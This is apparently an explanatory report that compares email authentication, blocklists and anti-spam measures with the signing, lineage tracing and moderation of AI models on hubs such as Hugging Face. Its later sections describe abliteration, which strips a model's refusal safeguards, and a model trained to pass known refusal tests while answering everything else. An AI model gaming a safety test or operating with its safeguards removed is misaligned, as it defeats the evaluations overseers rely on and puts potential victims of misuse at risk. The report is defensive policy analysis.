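Mailing lists cause more trouble. If Ana writes to a gardening list, the list's software may add "[gardening]" to the subject and an unsubscribe notice at the bottom. Ana's server signed the original text, so these changes break the DKIM signature. SPF may pass, but for the list's domain rather than the one in Ana's "From" line, so the message fails DMARC. If example.org's DMARC policy is to reject messages that fail, Ben may never see it. The list's software may also treat the rejections as a sign that Ben's mailbox no longer exists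 and unsubscribe him.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes directly to Ben | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fraudster uses the bank's domain throughout | Fails | No valid signature | Fails |
| Fraudster puts his own domain behind the bank's "From" line | Passes for his domain | Passes for his domain | Fails |
| Fraudster uses a lookalike domain | Passes | Passes | Passes |
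| University forwards Ana's message unchanged | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Mailing list adds a notice to Ana's message | Passes for the list's domain | Fails | Fails |

List operators have dealt with this for about a decade by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with one at the list's own domain. Some turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, so that replies still reach Bob. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. The message passes because its "From" line now names the list's domain instead of the author's. Ben's provider can verify that the list sent the message, but it has to trust the list that Ana wrote it.

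The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to do better. A list that used ARC would check Ana's message when it arrived and sign a note that it had passed before adding anything. Ben's provider could then verify that the list had signed the note, but not that the note was true, because a dishonest forwarder can accept a forgery and sign a statement that it passed. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) explains that a valid ARC record doesn't show that the forwarder deserves trust. ARC was therefore useful mainly to providers that already knew which forwarders were honest, and Red Sift's *IETF calls for end of ARC experiment* (2025) blames its failure on the lack of an internet-wide reputation system. Suped and Red Sift both sell or support DMARC services, but the standard's own editors also say that ARC never became widely used. Adams and Levine's *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*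 (April 2026) recommends that senders and receivers with no relationship to each other stop relying on ARC, and that its lessons be used in DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM.

### Forgeries against real providers

An email provider that can detect a forged message may still deliver it. In *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) sent forged messages to accounts they had opened at 35 popular providers. Most of the providers could detect the forgeries, but many, including Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud, still delivered some of them to the inbox. Only nine of the 35 displayed a visual warning on mail they couldn't verify. In a separate phishing test on real users, such warnings reduced risky clicks but didn't eliminate them. The findings are dated, since the study came before the bulk-sender rules and the current DMARC standard.

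Attackers could also use forwarding to forge mail. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 leading email providers and four mailing-list services. In one kind of attack, someone opens an account with a large provider, sends a forged message to it, and has the account forward the message to the victim. Many organizations use the same provider for their own mail and have put its servers on their SPF lists, so the forgery leaves from an approved machine. By combining such weaknesses, the researchers could forge mail from tens of thousands of popular domains, including the US State Department's, and deliver it to services such as Gmail and Outlook. SPF is reliable only if everyone who can send through a listed machine has the domain owner's permission, which is not the case when millions of strangers share the machine.

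The revised standard deliberately requires some leniency. Providers must not reject a message solely because the domain's owner asks for rejection, since the message may have come through a mailing list. They are supposed to consider other evidence, such as the usual pattern of that domain's mail. Herr and Levine concede that few providers take any such precaution and that their advice probably won't change that. Providers will therefore lose legitimate mail if they follow a domain's request strictly, but making exceptions gives forgers something to exploit.

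### Signing a model file

A model's publisher can sign its files much as a mail server signs a message. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for doing so. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if even one byte of the file changes. It then lists the hashes in a document and signs that document with the publisher's private key. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the hashes again, compare them with the list, and verify the signature with the publisher's public key.

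If the hashes match, the downloader knows that the holder of the key published exactly these files, whether the copy came from Hugging Face, another hub or a friend's portable drive. Ana's forwarded message likewise still carried a valid DKIM signature when a stranger's server delivered it. Nvidia already signs models in its own catalog and could encourage the practice on Hugging Face if its purchase goes through.

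If a volunteer compresses the model to 4 gigabytes so that it runs on a laptop, nearly every byte changes, and the developer's signature can't verify the new file. The same happens when a hospital fine-tunes the model on medical notes, even if the result behaves almost identically outside medicine. Mailing lists break email signatures in the same way, but a list usually alters a few lines, while compression or full fine-tuning can change the whole file. Much of what people download comes from repackagers such as lmstudio-community.

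The volunteer and the hospital can each sign their own version and attach a record that names the parent model and gives its hash. A later user can then verify that the hospital signed the file and that it claims to have started from the developer's model. Like an ARC note, the record is only a claim by its signer. The hospital's signature would be just as valid if the record named the wrong parent, by mistake or to hide something.

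Compression offers a way around this because it is usually a fixed calculation. Anyone with the signed parent and the same software and settings can repeat it and check whether the hashes match. A hub could also compress popular models itself and sign the results, so that users wouldn't have to trust a volunteer. Fine-tuning is much harder to check. Repeating it would require the hospital's private notes and a lot of computing power, and small rounding differences between processors could still change the bytes. These are inferences from how the methods work, and for most fine-tuned models the record of parentage will be only as reliable as the person who signed it.

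Signing also has the same limit as DKIM, because a person who strips a model's safeguards can still sign the result. Users who want such a model have no reason to insist on a signature. Mailbox providers could refuse to deliver unauthenticated mail because they stood between the sender and the reader. A hub could similarly require signatures for uploads, but it would learn very little from a signature made with a new key. Signing mainly protects people who want a particular publisher's model from getting an impostor's.

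### When someone else takes over the name

Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. In 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this was unsafe. After a publisher deleted an account, somebody else could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that still used those names would then fetch the new files. Unit 42 used this to run its own code on machines in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which still offered models from deleted accounts.

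Lapsed email domains allow much the same trick. If a company stops paying for its domain, a stranger can register it, publish a new SPF list and DKIM key, and send mail that passes DMARC in the company's name. The stranger also receives any mail still sent to the domain, which may include password resets. Authentication doesn't help, because under all three standards whoever controls the domain now counts as its rightful owner.

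Model signatures can protect better against an account takeover if the downloader has kept the original publisher's public key, because the new account holder won't have the matching private key and his files will fail the check. But some signing systems tie signatures to an email address and don't require a long-lived key. If the domain of the publisher's address has lapsed, whoever buys it might be able to sign as the publisher. The safest course for a company is to record the hash of the exact version it tested and refuse anything else. The company then has to approve every update itself, but this is a minor nuisance compared with the risk of running a stranger's code.

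### Working out a model's parent

All of this depends on publishers' cooperation, and many don't even list a parent for their models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent listed, and the hub doesn't verify the parents that are listed. Lineage tests try to infer a model's parent without the publisher's help. This is possible because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the derivative keeps many of its parent's peculiarities.

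Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, looked for these peculiarities in a model's answers. Their test gives the same short, random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated "control" models. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. It records the first token each model produces for each prompt, then calculates how often the suspect's token matches each of the others. If the suspect matches one possible parent significantly more often than it matches every other model in the comparison, the test identifies that model as the parent. The tester only needs to send prompts to the suspect, so the method also works on a model served by an inference provider.

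The team tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives. Extra prompts helped it find more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test started picking up similarities between unrelated models. Two medical models, for example, may answer alike because they learned from similar texts. The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. When the team used only four randomly chosen controls on its more varied group of models, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct.

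*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, favoring those that the original model gets wrong consistently and confidently and that an unrelated model answers differently. A shared correct answer is weak evidence, since any good model might give it, but a shared odd mistake is hard to explain unless one model comes from the other. Scholars use the same reasoning to work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied. In an illustration with 40 such questions, the instruction-following version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave its parent's answer 39 times, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same company, did so 10 times. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, at 32 to 21.

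Across 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues detected 87.8% of the true relationships while wrongly matching 1% of the unrelated pairs. Those rates are excellent for a dispute about two particular models, but much less impressive for searching a hub. Suppose a hub tests a million models against one base model that has 5,000 derivatives. At these rates, the test would find about 4,390 of the derivatives but also flag 9,950 unrelated models, so more than two-thirds of the matches would be wrong. The hub could use the test to decide which models to examine more closely, but it shouldn't remove any model on that basis alone.

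A hub has the model files, which provide much better evidence than a model's answers do. The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built samples the same positions in two models' weights and measures how similar the numbers are. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads only 100–300 megabytes of the roughly 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its uncompressed parent, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. In one case, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

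This could help hubs find copies of a model they want to remove. Most of the Hugging Face pages associated with safeguard removal hold compressed re-uploads. A search for identical files would miss these, but a comparison of weights should find many of them. Legitimate derivatives will also resemble the base model, so the hub would need to compare each suspected copy with both the banned version and the original. When two possible parents are closely related, the tool may not be able to identify the right one. For instance, it reports a tie when a fine-tuned model matches versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B about equally well.

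The accuracy figures also come from a small test. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which proposes another test based on weights, reports that earlier approaches can fail to tell models apart in many situations.

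Such a tool can't detect some derivatives. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, and the new weights need not resemble the old ones. People can also disguise a model's origin on purpose. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade their tests, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that attackers have defeated methods researchers previously thought robust. Lineage tests are therefore best at catching people who were careless about documentation or didn't expect anyone to look. That group probably includes most uploaders, but not the ones a hub would worry about most.

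Developers can prepare for this by planting a hidden signal, or watermark, in the weights before release. A watermark can't help identify models that were already released without one. Nikolić and colleagues find that watermarks often have trouble surviving ordinary customization. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning or editing the weights can also strip out mechanisms that label a model's output as AI-generated.

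A lineage test falls far short of proof and leaves much more room for argument than a valid DKIM signature does. In a July 2025 dispute, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in their weights. Unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative, so their tool returns no verdict in doubtful cases. Even when it finds a match, it reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation.

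### Conditions of use that disappear along the way

A model's origin also determines what people may do with it. Developers often attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on using them for disinformation, and expect these to apply to derivatives too. But the conditions are usually text on a web page or in a license file, so, unlike the parent's abilities, they aren't passed on through the weights. They appear with a derivative only if the person who uploads it repeats them.

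Descendants of a model with ethical restrictions on use usually stop displaying any such restriction within a few generations. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2025 and extracted just over a million links between parent models and their derivatives. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use and followed 133,812 of their descendants through up to ten generations. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations, so only about a fifth would still display one after three.

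The team also asked how often an outsider could tell from public information which conditions applied. By the seventh generation this was possible for only 9% of models. The team calls this point the "governance horizon", defined as the generation where the share drops below 20%. The loss at the start seems more important than the loss in long chains, because the first few generations contain the most models. An outsider could determine the conditions for just 38% of models one step from the original. The share then rose above half for some of the next few generations before collapsing.

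Merging complicates this further because the parent models may have different license conditions. When only some parents had restrictions, 6.6% of merged models carried a more permissive license, compared with 4.5% when all parents had them. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues caution that the models' age might explain part of it.

Conditions persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues examined packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code, starting from those with a strict license that requires derived works to stay open. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of licenses fell from 1 to 0.53 among packages one step away and to 0.42 after two steps, then roughly leveled off. They attribute this to the fact that packages list the other packages they need in machine-readable form. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a package that calls on another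 differs considerably from a model that contains altered copies of another's weights, and the two halves of the study measured different kinds of conditions.

A hub could try to restore the missing information. In the team's simulations, copying conditions from parent to child didn't move the horizon until the hub had dealt with more than half of the unclear cases, partly because many of those models had no ancestor with any stated conditions. Requiring a declaration for every model worked sooner. It moved the horizon from seven generations to an average of 8.5 when the hub enforced the rule in half of the unclear cases, and to 19.8 when it did so in three-quarters, although individual runs varied widely. But the simulated rule labeled a model "restrictive" whenever it had no ancestor to inherit from, so the clear answer it gave an outsider would sometimes be wrong.

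A model's origin is even harder to trace once the model becomes part of a product. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licenses on Hugging Face and GitHub, found that when developers built applications on models whose licenses restrict how people may use them, the applications kept that type of license in only 4.2% of cases. It advises rights holders to back up such licenses with contracts or restricted access.

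Even a license that survives may have little force. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are probably not subject to copyright, in which case a developer may have nothing to license. A contract might still bind the person who accepted it, but someone who gets the model from that person never agreed to anything. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction, even though people were openly using image models to make the sexual images that the licenses prohibited. A hub is in a stronger position than the developer in one respect, because it can make its own rules a condition of having an account and can take down a derivative that omits its parent's restrictions without first proving that anyone owns the weights.

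## Could shared blocklists and reputation work for models?

When a hub takes down a dangerous model, the staff of other hubs may never hear about it. Mail administrators had the same problem with spammers, and in the late 1990s they began sharing blocklists to address it. Hubs and inference providers could publish a similar list of models. They would first have to decide what each entry should name, and experience with email suggests that they would also have to tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

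### One lookup

*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes how a mail server checks an address against a blocklist. Suppose a machine with the address 192.0.2.99 connects to Ben's mail server, which uses a blocklist called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers in the address, adds the name of the list, and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the DNS as it would an ordinary domain. It reverses the numbers because a domain name has its most general part on the right, while an IP address has it on the left. If the address is on the list, the DNS returns a code, usually 127.0.0.2. If it isn't, the DNS returns an error saying that no such name exists, and the server continues with the connection.

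Different codes can stand for different reasons for a listing. *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that Spamhaus uses 127.0.0.2 for sources of spam and 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware. An entry can also include a short explanation, which Ben's server can copy into its rejection notice so that the sender's administrator knows what to fix. The server may keep the answer for a period that the list's operator chooses, perhaps a few minutes for a list of active spam sources or several days for a list that hardly changes.

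Ben's provider decides what to do with the answer. It can refuse the connection or count the listing as one factor in the message's score. Either way, Levine warns, the administrator hands part of the server's management to the people who run the list. Some operators who wanted to close a list have added every address on the internet to it, which would make a subscriber who hadn't noticed refuse all mail. Lists therefore have to include one test address and leave out another, so that a server can check both and stop using the list if either result is wrong.

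Few email administrators rely on more than one blocklist. Li, Lu and colleagues examined 190 million notices of failed delivery that Coremail, a large Chinese email company, had received over 15 months. They found 307,244 domains using blocklists, of which about 90% used Spamhaus and 95% relied on a single list. David Post had defended the early blocklists by arguing that subscribers could easily drop a careless one. Subscribers still can, but a sender listed by Spamhaus gains little from being absent from other lists. When the researchers got their own server onto Spamhaus's list, seven of 15 popular email services rejected more than 99% of its mail.

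### Getting onto a list and off it

Many list operators find spammers with spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. Operators leave these addresses where only address-harvesting software will find them. Anyone who writes to one has almost certainly not asked permission, so operators can list the sending machine with some confidence. Other operators use complaint feeds, which pass on messages users have reported as spam. Complaints are weaker evidence, because people also report newsletters they signed up for and forgot.

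A listing should not last forever, because the machine's owner may remove the infection or the address may pass to someone else. In tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, entries expired after seven to 30 days, depending on the list. Many operators also let the owner apply for earlier removal. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) summarizes a guide to good practice, which says that operators should publish their criteria and answer removal requests quickly, and that administrators should avoid lists that charge for removal.

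If a spammer moves to the next address, the blocklist operator can widen the listing. A single wildcard entry can cover all 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. The blocklist provider UCEPROTECT has separate lists for single addresses, blocks of addresses and everything that one network operator controls. Like the boycott of open relays, wider listings put pressure on the network's owner but also harm innocent customers.

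Spam traps also give attackers a way to frame honest senders. An attacker who discovers a trap address can sign it up for a company's newsletter. The company's server then sends mail to the trap, and the blocklist operator mistakes it for a spammer's. Li, Lu and colleagues tried this kind of attack on their own servers and got them onto the lists of 14 providers, in as little as three minutes and never more than 24 hours. Five of the 14 acknowledged the problem and one was willing to fix it. About half of the leading domains they checked send their mail through fewer than 20 servers, which would make them easier to block than a big mail company with hundreds.

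### How a sender earns a reputation

A blocklist records only whether a sender is blocked, while a large mailbox provider usually keeps a running score for each address and domain that sends to it. Complaints, messages to nonexistent mailboxes and sudden jumps in volume lower the score, and a steady history of mail that people open and keep raises it.

New senders start slowly because they have no history. If a bookshop registers a domain and sends 50,000 newsletters on its first morning, it looks to the email provider much like a newly infected computer, so many of the messages may end up in spam folders. If the shop starts with 500 a day and doubles the number every three days, it will reach 50,000 a day in about three weeks. This lets the provider judge the shop from a small number of messages. If 5% of recipients complain, the provider will have 25 complaints after the first day and can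 refuse the rest, having let through 500 unwanted messages instead of 50,000.

Shared blocklists work only if a sender can't easily discard a bad reputation. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, such as 192.0.2.99, and nearly all of them already belong to somebody, so a spammer who ruins one address's reputation has to rent or steal another, or infect a computer that has one. A new domain costs only a few dollars, but its owner needs a few weeks of good behavior to build its reputation.

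A list of single identifiers is useless when identifiers are as plentiful as they are in IPv6, the newer type of IP address. A single home connection typically gets at least 18 quintillion addresses, so a spammer could use a new one for every message and never run out. The blocklist operator has to list whole ranges instead, and guess how many of the addresses in each range belong to the same customer.

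### How often email blocklists are wrong

Blocklists miss a lot of spam, and they differ greatly in how much legitimate mail they block. *Shades of Grey*, by Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, compared four blocklists on the mail of a large academic network over ten days in June 2008. The network received just over a million messages, about 80% of them spam. The study identified spam with SpamAssassin, a widely used filter. On hand-sorted mailboxes, SpamAssassin misclassified about 0.5% of the legitimate mail and 5% of the spam.

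| Blocklist | Spam it missed | Ordinary mail it would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |

Using several lists together would have caught more, but about 21% of the spam came from addresses on none of them. Only 100 of the 67,442 sources that escaped the lists sent this network 20 messages or more, so a spam trap would have had little chance of receiving mail from the others. Many of SORBS's mistakes involved servers that spammers shared with honest people, including six of Google's mail servers. The real figures may be somewhat worse than those in the table, because SpamAssassin can use blocklists itself, and its results would then tend to match theirs. The study is also old and covers one network, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of today's rates.

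Later work found that lists of the same kind of threat often have little in common. For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 lists of suspicious addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. More than 97% of the addresses on the spam lists appeared on only one of them. Sinha and colleagues had found much more agreement, with Spamhaus and SpamCop both catching 57% of the spam. The two studies used different lists, and part of the difference in results is probably that Sinha and colleagues counted messages, while the later study counted every address, however little it sent.

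Coverage was worst for machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, which was also where the researchers could measure it best. They monitored a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses and recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. All the scanning lists together contained 1.7% of them. The lists did better on the most active scanners, but still contained only about a tenth of those that tried more than 10,000 addresses in a day. Of the 47 lists, 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox.

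Paying for a list doesn't seem to solve this. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites research by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid data of two leading security vendors and found only 2.5–4.0% overlap for attackers that both tracked. *A different cup of TI* reports that when an entry did appear in both vendors' data, the second vendor listed it about a month after the first on average. The customers interviewed for that study cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time.

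Reused addresses cause another kind of error. Many households or students can share one public address, so a single infected laptop can get all of them blocked. An address can also pass to a new customer overnight while still listed. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public lists for both problems. About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that several people were using at once, and about 53% contained at least one from a pool whose addresses changed hands daily. A listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users for up to 44 days.

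Of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists, the team found about 29,700 with several simultaneous users, or a little over 1%. But its method could detect only people using BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, so the true number is certainly higher. The longer of its two observation periods lasted exactly 44 days, and some listings may have continued after it ended.

*BLAG* (Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu) proposes evaluating many blocklists and combining them into a better one. Large mailbox providers similarly weigh a listing together with a message's text, its authentication and the sender's record. Email can tolerate poor lists because providers also use many other checks, but a list of models would have fewer checks to back it up.

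### What would an entry name?

An IP address is an obvious thing to put on a mail blocklist because every connection has one. A model has no single equivalent, so an entry could name a file, a page on a hub, an uploader, a family of related models or a kind of behavior. The strengths and weaknesses of these options described below are inferred from how hubs and model files work.

The most precise way for a blocklist to identify a model is by its file's hash. A hub could check a hash instantly, and the entry would never need to expire, since an identical file can't become harmless later. Security companies already share such lists for malicious software. Li, Dunn and colleagues compared eight of them and found almost no overlap. The largest had 944,257 entries, and more than 99.99% of them were on none of the other lists. It also included over a thousand hashes of well-known legitimate programs.

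For models, the bigger weakness of a hash list is that any change to a file changes its hash, so every compressed copy would need its own entry. The list would be good at catching people who re-upload a file unaltered, but nearly useless against anyone who knew about it, because they could change the file slightly first.

An entry could instead name a repository, the page on a hub where a model's files are kept. Users and journalists report models this way, so this list would be the easiest to start. But the uploader can rename the page or post the same files elsewhere. The uploader can also replace the files after somebody has checked them, so a repository's listing or approval may no longer be correct.

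Listing uploaders would cover their future models as well as existing ones, but it would also block their harmless work, even if only one file was bad. If a list named a big repackager such as lmstudio-community because of one model with its safeguards removed, subscribers would lose thousands of ordinary models. SORBS made the same mistake with Google's mail servers.

A lineage entry would cover a model and everything that closely resembles it, including compressed copies. It is the closest equivalent to listing a whole network of IP addresses, which can also block legitimate senders. A loose similarity test would block legitimate derivatives of the same base model, while a strict one would let an abuser escape the listing by training the model a little further. Someone could also frame a rival developer by stripping the safeguards from its model, uploading the result and reporting it, in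 the hope that the listing would spread to the whole model family.

The last possibility is to list models by what they do in a test. This is closest to what people worry about, and changing a model's name or file wouldn't get around it. But a refusal test alone isn't enough, because a tiny model that refuses nothing may know too little to help anybody. The tester must also measure whether the answers would work, which would add to the cost of testing a whole hub. An uploader could also train a model to refuse the questions in a known test and answer everything else.

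A practical list would probably identify each model in several ways. For example, if a tester showed that a model gives working instructions for breaking into computers, its entry could include its hash, its page and a measurement of its weights for finding close copies. Hubs could remove exact copies automatically and have a person examine other matches.

### Why hub accounts make poor identifiers

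Most model publishers have a name and a history on a hub, so it seems natural to score them as email systems score senders. This would work quite well for large publishers. A company that has published good models for five years has a reputation to lose, and its customers would notice if its score fell.

Reputation is less effective against new accounts, because opening one on a model hub takes only a few minutes. Someone who loses an account can open another and post the same file that day. The hub could restrict new accounts at first, as mailbox providers do, perhaps by leaving their models out of search results or limiting downloads for the first month. This works for email because a spammer gains almost nothing from the first 500 messages, but if a hub allowed 500 downloads of a dangerous model, anyone who downloaded it could pass it on.

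A fee would make accounts scarcer. Lemmer-Webber considered charging people to distribute messages on independent social networks. She thought it would keep out abusers with little money, but disliked the idea of people paying to take part. Students and hobbyists would raise the same objection to a fee on a model hub. The fee might also deter less abuse there than in email, because a spammer may need thousands of accounts while a model publisher needs only one. At $20 each, ten replacement accounts a year would cost $200, which is trivial for a criminal business.

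It is also unclear whose opinion should count toward the score. People who receive spam report it, so complaints are a rough guide to who sends it. But people who download a model with its safeguards removed usually wanted it that way, and may praise it. Victims of an attack can't report the model because they don't know which one the attacker used. If a hub calculated reputation from downloads and likes, some of the most popular publishers of these models would rank near the top.

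### Malware scanning as a working example

Hubs already screen uploads for one kind of danger, files that attack the computer that opens them. Many model files use pickle, a format from the Python programming language that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading the file can run those instructions, which might steal passwords or give a stranger control of the machine. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that more than 55% of the models they collected from Hugging Face used pickle or a format based on it.

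Hugging Face ran an antivirus program on uploads and listed the functions that each pickle file called. The list is a crude test because honest programmers use many of the same functions as attackers. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that also traced what the code did, such as whether it collected a user's details and sent them to another computer. They ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face that the financial company Ant Group maintained, and reviewed suspicious results by hand.

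The team found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. They also recorded 4,639 uses of risky functions in models and in the scripts that load datasets. Of these, 91.2% were calls to getattr, a common Python function that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe, and the team found no malicious use of it. A scanner that flagged every risky function would therefore have been wrong at least nine times in ten. Some of the code that looked plainly malicious turned out to be harmless demonstrations by researchers. Nobody knows how many malicious models the tool missed, because there was no reliable collection of known examples to test it on.

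The study also found what looks like an abuser changing accounts. The security company JFrog had earlier exposed a malicious model, and the account that posted it had disappeared. Zhao and colleagues found similar code in a model with a similar name under a different account. That account had posted ten malicious models, which connected to servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. A blocklist of known malicious code might have caught these models, which a blocklist of accounts would have missed.

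These results describe the hub in mid-2024, when it had about a quarter as many models as it has now, so they don't measure current scanning. The study still shows that a hub can search for a precisely defined danger at very large scale. But malware scanning has two advantages that a search for misusable models would lack. First, downloaders don't want malware, so they have good reason to heed a warning. Second, a newer format called Safetensors prevents hidden programs by storing only numbers, whereas no format can keep out a dangerous ability, because the ability is in the numbers.

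### The model that Hugging Face removed in October 2026

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the company seems to apply these rules unevenly. In July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration removes a model's safeguards by disabling the small part of its internal machinery responsible for refusals.

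In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber use. It left up the same uploader's other models, including another abliterated GLM-5.3. Users could get that model by accepting some conditions, and in the uploader's own tests it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A GLM-5.3 derivative from a different publisher also remained, although it was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

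The hub appears to have acted only against a single repository, perhaps because of its name, and not against the uploader or the family of models. If so, an uploader could respond by choosing a less conspicuous name. However, this is only one removal, so it may not reflect a general policy.

There is a reasonable case for leaving many of these models alone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". People who defend computer networks sometimes need such a model too, as Hugging Face's staff learned when a hosted model refused to help them investigate an intrusion. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering the finished models to everyone. That distinction matters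 more as the models improve. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of its attempts.

### Finding 6,500 models among 3 million

Even with an agreed definition, a hub that searched for these models automatically would get many false matches, as it would with a lineage test. Suppose, for illustration, that it wants to find 6,500 models among 3 million, and its test detects 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It would correctly flag about 6,200 models and wrongly flag about 30,000. The figure of 6,500 comes from tags, which don't prove a harmful purpose and which some uploaders leave off.

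The test would correctly flag 6,175 models. It would also flag 29,935 harmless models, which is 1% of the 2,993,500 on the hub. Only about 17% of the 36,110 flags would be correct. If the hub removed every flagged model, it would remove nearly five harmless models for each harmful one. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

The same test would work well on email. Spam made up about 45% of all mail in 2025, so 1,000 messages would include about 450 spam messages. The test would catch about 428 of them and wrongly flag five or six of the other 550, so almost 99% of its flags would be correct. Spam filters work well partly because spam is so common. Misusable models are rare, and malicious files are rarer still. At the proportion that Zhao and colleagues found, only about 1% of the test's flags would be correct.

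A hub could have people review the flags before it removed anything. At ten minutes each, 36,110 flags would take about 6,000 hours, or a year of work for three people. A large company could afford that, though ten minutes may be too short to judge a model that is dangerous only when a skilled person uses it.

Starting with widely used models would take less work. If 30,000 models had more than 10,000 downloads each, and 500 of those were targets, the same test would produce 475 correct flags and 295 wrong ones. Reviewers could check all 770 flagged models in about 130 hours. The hub would miss dangerous models with few downloads, at least until they became popular, but those models have reached the fewest people.

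A company that chooses models for its own staff can use a whitelist, which is simpler. Levine describes email whitelists, which work like blocklists but name the senders whose mail a server should accept. Mail servers can't rely on them alone because people need to hear from strangers. A company that uses five models doesn't need to accept unfamiliar ones, so it can list those five and refuse the rest without deciding whether any of the other 3 million are dangerous.

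## Does cutting off hosts and payments reduce abuse or move it?

Blocklists and reputation scores work only if someone recognizes the abuse when it arrives. Another approach is to take away something the abusers need, such as their servers or bank accounts. People fighting spam have tried both, and researchers measured the results unusually well. Spam soon recovered after its operators lost a major host, but some sellers went out of business because they lost their banks. Payment companies have since pressured a site that shares AI models, and the models it banned soon turned up elsewhere.

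### What a spammer earns

Spammers don't publish their earnings, so for years people guessed at them. One widely quoted guess in 2008 was that a single botnet, Storm, made "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, found a way to check such guesses. Most of Storm's infected computers received their orders through other infected computers. The team infected eight of its own machines, let them become go-betweens, and altered some of the orders they passed on. Computers that received the altered orders sent Storm's usual spam to its usual targets, but with links to websites the team had built. One was a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy that never collected card details.

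Kanich and colleagues tracked almost 350 million pharmacy emails over 26 days and counted 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. All but one were for "male-enhancement" products, and together they would have brought in $2,731.88. The team counted a sale whenever someone reached the purchase page, so some buyers might have backed out before paying. The team also warns against applying this rate to other spam, since it comes from one botnet's campaigns.

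The team's machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's activity. Scaling up from that share, Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole botnet sold about $9,500 of pharmacy goods a day during the campaign, or roughly $3.5 million a year if the campaign ran continuously. That is a decent business, but far less than millions of dollars a day, and the company running the pharmacy probably kept about half the revenue.

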